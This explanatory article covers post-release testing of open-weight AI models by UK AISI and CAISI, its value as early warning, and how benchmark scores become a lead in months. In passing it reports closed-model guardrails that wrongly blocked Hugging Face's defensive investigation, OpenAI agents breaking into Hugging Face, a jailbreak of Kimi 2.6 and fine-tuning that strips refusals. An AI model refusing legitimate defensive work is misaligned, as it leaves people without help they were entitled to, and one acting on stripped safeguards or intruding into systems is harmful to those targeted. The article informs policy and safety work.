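# Testing open-weight AI models after release as early warning for later releases

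## What open-weight models are and why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published such models, and since 2025 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released many of the most capable ones. People can use a closed-weight model only through an interface that its developer controls, usually a website, an app or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed-weight.

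The strongest models have consistently been closed, but their lead has shrunk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two recent open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyberattack skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now test leading open-weight models as they appear. Much of this testing happens after the files are public, and people disagree about whether tests that late can still change anything.

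### What a person can do with the weights

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A language model's weights start at arbitrary values, and training on a vast quantity of text changes them until the model predicts text well. The weights contain whatever the model has learned. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion weights, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gave the download size as 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Anyone who has those files and suitable software has the model. They don't need the training data or training code, which is why many writers distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source".

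A model the size of GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so a user rents or buys data-centre hardware, or pays a company that hosts a copy. Outside hosts can also help the developer meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Publishing the weights would let other organisations carry part of the load.

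The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt it to a new purpose, such as handling a neglected language, matching a hospital's style of notes, or complying with requests that the original model refused. Compression, or quantization, stores each number with less precision. Cutting GLM-5.2 from sixteen bits per number to eight would halve the download to roughly 0.75 terabytes. The holder can also merge the weights with those of another model, or put the unchanged model inside an agent, a program that lets it operate software tools. The holder can then pass the result on, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) stresses that none of these steps requires the original developer's cooperation or knowledge.

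A derivative is a model that someone makes from a released one by further training, compression or merging. A successor is a later model from the same developer, as GLM-5.2 was to GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. More loosely, "successor" can mean the next leading open-weight model from any developer. A developer might publish one successor in a year while other people make hundreds of derivatives of its current model.

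Skill and money still limit what people do with the largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from repurposing these models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes expertise. It also notes that this gives little protection once one capable group has altered a model, because the group can share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves.

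### The controls a developer gives up

The developer of a closed-weight model sees the requests that reach its servers and can act on them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could take each of these steps only because Claude ran on a system it oversaw.

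| What the developer of a closed-weight model can do | What is left after it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Monitor use, detect abuse and trace it to an account | Monitoring of its own hosted service only; private copies send nothing back |
| Check who customers are, limit their usage, ban them | The same powers over its own customers, none over people who downloaded the files |
| Screen requests and answers with separate filtering software | It can publish a filter beside the model, which users can switch off |
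| Repair a weak safeguard for every user at once | It can publish a corrected version, which nobody has to install |
| Withdraw the model | It can close its own service and ask platforms to remove the files; existing copies keep working |

The refusals a model learned in training are part of its released weights, but people who have the weights can often remove those refusals with modest effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

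Removing a model's files from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face (the main public library of models) is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But removal does not affect copies that people already hold, and a developer can bypass these sites from the start. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which had released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down.

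The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. UK AISI stated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. When someone gets around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the vulnerability and cut off the user, whereas with a published model it can only improve the safeguards in its next release. A company can publish a closed model later, but it cannot close a model it has already published.

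### Why people want open weights

The permanence of open-weight models worries security officials, but it is also part of the models' appeal. UK AISI wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models offer a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. An organisation can adapt a model to a specific job and host it privately, keeping its documents on its own machines and paying only for computing. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, needs direct access to the weights.

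AISI also compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

Independence from a provider mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reverse-engineer the attack, but the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attempted exploit and blocked it. According to CBS News, the company turned to open-weight models instead. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in open weights, urged policymakers not to prohibit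 them, and argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he doubted the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

### Who tests, and when

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it was renamed CAISI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Its assessments from summer 2026 use the name CAISI. Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and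 assess foreign models, including checking them for backdoors.

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by its own count it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It concentrates on the most capable models and tests open ones partly to follow how abilities spread.

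Independent groups test models without a government mandate and often without the developer's involvement. Mindgard, a security company, got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in September 2026 and reported the weakness to Moonshot, which had not replied when CBS News published its account. The start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. These groups are independent to different degrees. iAfrica reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but developed another set of benchmarks with Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models.

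These testers can reach a model at three moments. The first is before release. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models at this stage, before publishing them in August 2025. A bad result can have the most effect then, because the developer can still retrain the model, delay it or keep it closed. But outsiders can test the model only if the developer invites them, and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

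Some developers sell access to a hosted version shortly before they publish the weights. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes tested the model jointly in the interval and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One test used a cyber range, a simulated corporate network, with no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

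Testing quickly limited the results, because Moonshot's hosting setup restricted which evaluations the institutes could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability also rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The results came out four days before the weights were due, when Moonshot could in principle still have withheld them. The Decoder confirmed in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* that the company went ahead with the release.

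Once a model's weights are published, nobody needs permission to download and run it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, three weeks after release. This let it test the model much more widely than the institutes could later test Kimi K3. It ran nine benchmarks of ability in cyber, software, science and mathematics, and also tested the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking by malicious instructions.

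Independent access also let CAISI check the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had built and never published, so that no model could have trained on the questions.

A post-release test is any evaluation that someone runs once the public can use the model, whether through a hosted service or from downloaded files. The difference still matters because the developer keeps every control in the table above as long as the model is only hosted.

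### The three things a result may describe

Readers can use a score for GLM-5.2 to draw conclusions about that model, the derivatives people will make from it, or the models that will follow it, but each kind of conclusion needs its own evidence.

Even the first score depends on the test settings, the budget and the amount of elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. UK AISI judged that its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not pursued specific improvements.

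CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed, eight-bit form, which Z.ai itself appears to serve to its customers. To check whether this version performed like the original, CAISI reran two of the benchmarks on which Z.ai had reported scores and reproduced the results. It did not test a more drastic change, the removal of the model's trained refusals. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it measured misuse only through prompting.

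Successors pose a different problem because they do not yet exist when the test takes place. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks, but cautioned that the finding was "not predictive" of whether future open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. In the joint test of July 2026, Kimi K3, a successor in the looser sense, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Whether a series of such measurements can support a forecast depends on how steady the gap has been from one release to the next.

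## Which decisions a test can still change after the weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold that model, whatever testers find. Test results can still inform other people's decisions about that model and later ones.

| Decision | Who makes it | How long a test can still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold, delay or retrain the model | Its developer | Until the weights are public |
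| Host the model or use it at work | Cloud companies and their customers | At any time |
| Take harmful derivatives off public platforms | The platforms | At any time, although existing copies survive |
| Repair software, filter attacks, control dangerous materials | Companies, public services, regulators | Until an attacker uses the ability in question |
| Publish the successor's weights | The same developer | Until the successor is out |
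| Set rules for later releases | Governments | Until an open-weight model with the feared ability is out |

Many of these decisions concern things outside the model. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the most effective way to reduce risk will often lie "downstream of the model weights". It mentioned better filters for fraudulent email, limits on physical materials and computer systems that better withstand attack. It also said that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal tools such as takedown requests. A troubling result for a model the size of GLM-5.2 could therefore still influence the companies that host it.

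Platforms can also act on modified versions of a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) discusses the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Many of these generators run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. But platforms can remove versions tuned for this purpose, as well as the pictures themselves.

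### The argument that tests come too late

The argument against testing published models is that anyone can obtain and misuse them from the day of release, while testers need days or weeks to produce a result, and even an alarming result cannot remove the files. Testers also have limited staff and computing power, which they could spend instead on unreleased models, whose developers could still delay release or strengthen safeguards. And if testers want to know what open-weight models will soon be able to do, they can test the closed models that reach those capabilities first.

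NTIA warned that "it may be impossible to wholly remove" an ability that has already spread through open-weight models, and concluded that restrictions work best before then. It also recommended audits of the most capable closed models, because their abilities are a good guide to what open-weight models will do later. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants leading developers to share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for standards with clear thresholds for publishing weights and warns that the models' "dangers may only become clear after a major misuse".

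Testing after release comes too late to prevent the release of the model under test, but testers often could not have started earlier. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for extra safety testing and trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks, they report, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. For models like these, outsiders can either test after release or rely on the developer's word.

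Testing closed models is also an incomplete substitute for testing open-weight ones. It can reveal an ability that open-weight models may acquire, but not how long they will take to acquire it. Estimating that delay requires testing open-weight models as they come out and finding the earlier closed models that they match.

### The argument that late tests work as forecasts

People who defend testing a model after its release are usually thinking of the next release. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, defenders can use that model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This preparation time ends when an open-weight model has the same ability, because attackers can then use it without the safeguards.

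In 2024, NTIA had already proposed measuring this interval, which it called the "policymaking runway". It wanted the government to maintain a set of leading indicators, meaning measurements of abilities that open-weight models do not have yet but probably will. NTIA argued for this because "harms from open models are difficult to undo once the weights are released". It suggested comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time, which requires someone to keep testing the open ones.

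The length of the gap matters for planning. UK AISI estimated it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. A defender who relied on the older estimate would have had two or three months less than expected with the newer models. Clark expects the gap to be central to politics, writing that "the next few years are going to be defined by the gap". In his view, most AI policy assumes that a small number of companies control the models and can therefore screen users and block misuse. That assumption no longer holds once a strong model's weights are public.

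NTIA was less sure that anyone could make the forecasts it wanted. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its warning that "it is difficult to extrapolate their capabilities" from current evidence. NTIA also said that even a perfect forecast of performance would leave the risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify. For example, even if we could predict that an open-weight model will soon solve a certain class of hacking problem, it would still be hard to predict how many more break-ins will follow.

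Scott Alexander accepts the forecast but doubts that anyone will act on it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and expects the gap to stay that size. For the risk that AI systems escape control, he thinks six months would give well-behaved closed models time to warn people and help them prepare. He argues that criminal misuse is different because societies resist precautions against a disaster that has not happened, then accept drastic measures as soon as it has. He thinks campaigners for early restrictions would use up their political influence and lose anyway. He would rather tell the public "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action", and let governments respond to the first serious incident.

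This depends on the first incident being small. Alexander expects it to be, since AI should make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. The strongest objection, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. His argument also applies mainly to bans, which need broad political support, whereas a hospital that replaces its outdated servers in response to a test result needs only its own management to agree.

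### Whether a dangerous score means added danger

A forecast also has to estimate marginal risk, the danger an open-weight model adds beyond what closed models and existing technologies such as web search already make possible. In a February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging open-weight models this way. A model that can explain how to cultivate a pathogen adds little risk if the same explanation is easy to find online.

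Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They argued that those studies were not enough on their own to demonstrate that open weights had increased the danger to society, though they did not call the studies wrong.

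They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. At the time, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models. For sexual images of people who had not consented, they found considerable marginal risk and few good defences.

The cyber judgement is the most out of date. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once given initial access. This removes part of the reason for calling the risk low, which rested on what open models could do in early 2024, though it does not show that criminals have used the model this way. Kapoor and colleagues had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools. They expected marginal risk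 to change as models and defences developed, so keeping their analysis up to date always required later tests.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes that tested Kimi K3 switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was much worse than those models at exploiting software flaws, but it helped without objecting. A criminal choosing between the two would meet the American model with its safeguards on. The added danger from Kimi K3 therefore depends on how much of the closed model's ability a criminal could actually use, which the difference in raw scores does not measure.

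OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, open or closed. If every developer reasons this way, the baseline moves with each release, and each one can seem to add little even when the releases together have greatly expanded what an attacker can do. Dated tests of each published model would let someone compare the latest one with what was available two years earlier, as well as with last month's release.

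Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

A third position is that testing after release is useful only if someone has already agreed what to do about a bad result. NTIA came closest to setting this out in detail, in a report required by President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It received 332 public comments and considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or promoting them. The report, published on 30 July 2024, recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor risks but "refrain from immediately restricting" the weights of the largest models (NTIA, 2024).

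NTIA did not think the evidence justified restrictions, but it did not rule them out for the future. It feared that an immediate ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to settle the question. It also recognised that waiting was risky, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a model with the ability that warranted it.

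NTIA proposed preparing decisions in advance. For each risk, the government would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and list the responses it would consider once an indicator passed its threshold. An appendix gives an example for weapons. Its two indicators are how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could obtain the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the appendix suggests that the government consider restricting either certain classes of model or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, it suggests doing nothing. NTIA offered this as a template and left the real thresholds to specialists. Controls on materials would still work after a model's weights were public, unlike a restriction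 on those weights.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes tying tests to the decision to publish. It suggests that Congress protect AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations". Testing one of these models after release could influence the criteria the next one must meet.

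Agreeing on rules in advance partly answers Alexander's objection, because people may accept a conditional rule more readily than an immediate sacrifice. But thresholds go out of date. NTIA gave the example of the executive order behind its own report, which defined models of concern partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, made a broader version of this complaint in August 2026, saying that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" adoption.

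Since 2024, American policy has adopted the monitoring more than the thresholds. CAISI now tracks the cyber abilities of American and Chinese models over time, which is close to the runway measurement that NTIA wanted. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for the government to examine advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said that exempted models might still face review later if their abilities jump. That would be a kind of threshold, but the White House does not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check how large a jump would trigger a review.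 The exemption leaves tests after release as the government's most dependable way to examine these models.

### What a test is worth

Decision theorists have a way to state what these positions disagree about. The value of information is the expected result of the best choice a person can make after seeing a test, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

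A test's value is how much better things turn out, on average, when a person sees the result and then picks the best action than when they have to pick one action without knowing the result. The average weights each possible result by its probability. The test is worth nothing if only one action is available or if one action is best whatever the test finds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next open-weight release has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Defenders lose 10 if the model is dangerous and they are unprepared. Preparing averts all the harm, but they lose 1 whether or not the model is dangerous. Without further information, they lose 2 on average (20% of 10) by doing nothing and 1 by preparing, so they should prepare.

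Suppose the next release has a 20% chance of being dangerous, preparing for it costs defenders 1 unit, and facing a dangerous release unprepared costs them 10. Without a test, their best choice is to always prepare, at a cost of 1. Now suppose a test of the current model gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the next release will be dangerous, and a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it will be safe. The chance of a correct warning is 16% (80% of 20%), and the chance of a false alarm is 8% (10% of 80%). Defenders who prepare only after a warning therefore do so 24% of the time, at an average cost of 0.24. In another 4% of cases the test misses a dangerous release, which adds 0.40 to the average cost. The total is 0.64, so the test saves defenders 0.36, which is the most they should be willing to pay for it.

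| Illustrative policy | Average cost of preparing | Average harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always prepare | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prepare after a warning from the test | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Prepare when a coin lands heads | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Prepare after a warning that comes too late to help | 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 |

A coin flip has no value as a warning because it carries no information. Defenders who understand this will ignore it and prepare anyway, at a cost of 1, while those who act on it do worse than if they had never flipped the coin. A warning that comes too late for preparation to work also has no value, and the best policy is again to prepare from the start. Waiting for the late warning before preparing costs more than twice as much.

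Testing an open-weight model after release can be useful as an early warning only if a decision is still open, the finding predicts something about the next model, and there is time to act.

Whether a test can still change a decision depends partly on what the response costs. In the example, a warning raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 67%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 5%. If preparing cost less than about 0.5, defenders should do it even without a warning, so the test would not change their decision. *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* (Semafor, July 2026) takes roughly this view. It calls a ban on Chinese open models futile to enforce and urges people "to start preparing now" for powerful models without guardrails. Routine security updates are probably also worth doing whatever the test shows.

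At the other end, defenders should not respond, even after a warning, if the response costs more than about 6.7. Opponents of restrictions think a ban on open weights is this expensive. The Cato Institute considers the loss of innovation and liberty from government restriction a greater risk at present than any security problem with open models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council would rather have prosecutors pursue harmful conduct than have Congress ban models. Someone who accepts these estimates could reject a test result as grounds for a ban and still use it to decide which systems to repair first.

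The finding also has to predict well enough to change the choice, which takes more than doing better than chance. Suppose the test in the example kept its 10% false alarm rate but caught only 60% of dangerous releases. The average cost would be 1, the same as always preparing. The test would still be informative, but the losses from the releases it missed would cancel the savings from the unnecessary preparation it avoided. To judge whether a real test predicts well enough, testers would need a record of earlier warnings and what followed them.

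If a warning arrives when preparation can avert only part of the harm, the average cost of waiting for the test rises. In the example, it passes 1 once preparation averts less than about 78% of the harm, and defenders would then do better to prepare from the start.

In 2026, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came only 19 days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3, a stronger model. A company can install urgent software updates in that time, but it probably can't replace old equipment, and a legislature can't pass a law. Anyone whose response takes months has to start when a closed model first shows the ability being tested. They can then use tests of open-weight models to judge how much time they have left to prepare.

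## How test scores become a gap measured in months

Testing an open-weight model shows what share of the tasks it solves. To convert that share into a gap in months, testers put models from different dates on a common scale and estimate when closed models reached the open model's level. Both steps involve choices, and in spring 2026 estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranged from about two months behind to about eight. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation a week later, in enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

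### Testing V4 Pro under fixed conditions

CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 processors in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. A configuration mistake can make a model score below its ability, so CAISI checked its setup by rerunning GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. This makes a gross configuration error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the setup worked properly on long tasks, in which a model has to use tools and keep track of its work over many steps.

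For the long tasks, CAISI gave every model the same agent, a simple program from the Inspect evaluation software that lets the model reason, run a command, read the output and repeat. CAISI also limited how much each model could read and write, using a weighted count of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It counted output in full, each distinct token of input at 23%, and all input, including rereading, at 2%. For example, an agent that wrote 600,000 tokens and read 1 million distinct tokens, or 8.5 million with repeats, would use exactly 1 million weighted tokens. That was the limit on the hacking benchmark and on PortBench. The limit on SWE-Bench Verified was 500,000.

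The suite had nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out: PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark and tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 285 difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: real faults in public code | 81% | 79% | 74% |
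| Software | PortBench: rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience: olympiad and PhD-level problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond: graduate multiple-choice questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
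| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024: school competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025: school competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and inferred the results of the rest with the statistical model described below.

### One scale for 35 models

The nine percentages do not give a ranking by themselves. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and older models took some tests that V4 Pro did not. CAISI therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model plays the part of a student and each task the part of an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

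P(model *i* solves task *j*) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

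The ability score in the table is easiest to read through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI published the abilities on a stretched scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds. (Its V4 Pro evaluation gives the scale as three times the odds for every 200 points, which is the same thing after rounding.)

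GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is 10^(460/400), or about 14. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of ±28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio is between about 11 and 18.

The practical effect of a ratio of 14 depends on the task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 39% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 50% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and a test made of such tasks would barely separate the two models. The school mathematics contests are close to this case.

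Calculating odds directly from the hacking percentages, 71% and 32%, gives a ratio of about 5 instead of 14. Some difference of this kind is normal because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which pull the two averages together.

The formula also assumes that one number can measure a model's ability at every kind of task. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but scored 33 points lower on abstract reasoning, and a single score of 800 doesn't show that difference. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July.

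### From 460 points to eight months

To convert scores into months, CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew straight trend lines through the frontier models of the United States and of China. The gap is the horizontal distance on that chart, or how much earlier an American model reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

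Points can be roughly converted to months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4 Pro came out. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks.

DeepSeek's own technical report gave a very different answer. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The table above explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are close on six of the nine benchmarks, with V4 Pro ahead on four and behind on two, by five points and by one. Those six results alone would support DeepSeek's conclusion, but V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three (the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2).

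### The argument over CAISI's benchmarks

Brand and Lambert (2026) objected to these three results in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a survey of open models in their Interconnects newsletter. They pointed out that one score was an extrapolation, one came from a benchmark that nobody outside CAISI could inspect, and one used a different scoring method from ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In their view, these results account for the large difference in ability scores and may exaggerate it.

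The weighting adds to the influence of the hacking challenges, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. Among the tests V4 Pro took, the hacking challenges are the only cyber benchmark and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning, so each makes up a whole domain. PortBench shares the software domain with one other benchmark. Together, these three benchmarks make up half the total weight, while the three mathematics contests share a fifth.

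CAISI had anticipated part of this objection, stating in the evaluation that it had committed to its overall suite beforehand and had not chosen benchmarks by their results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it chose tests that a Chinese model would fail. It leaves open whether five equal domains are the right mixture, since a suite fixed in advance can still lean towards one side's strengths. CAISI's presentation was less neutral than its calculation. In the chart that contrasts its findings with DeepSeek's, the CAISI half shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, although the ability score uses all the benchmarks.

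The two held-out tests deserve more trust than two tests usually would, because public questions can end up in training data, and a benchmark on which every model scores above 90% shows little about which model is better. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own estimate of the gap, notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. If that is right, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose understate the gap. The extrapolated hacking score is weaker evidence, because it depends on the same statistical model that then uses it.

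Brand and Lambert also criticised the agent program CAISI used, which ran models in a simple loop with a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work in fuller coding programs such as Claude Code or OpenCode. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside agent programs raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal one, although the difference had since shrunk. A better agent would also raise closed models' scores, so it would narrow the gap only if open models gained more. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks the closed models' lead is larger than Brand believes.

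The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made a more political complaint, that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Its only evidence was that the gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. A steady gap is closer to CAISI's own wording than the headline implies, since CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". The description of the chart as showing a widening gap came from The Decoder and from Brand and Lambert.

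### UK AISI's method of matching models

In its July 2026 study, UK AISI ran open and closed models on the same tests, looked for the closed model that each open model equalled, and counted the months between their release dates. This expressed the gap in months without an ability scale.

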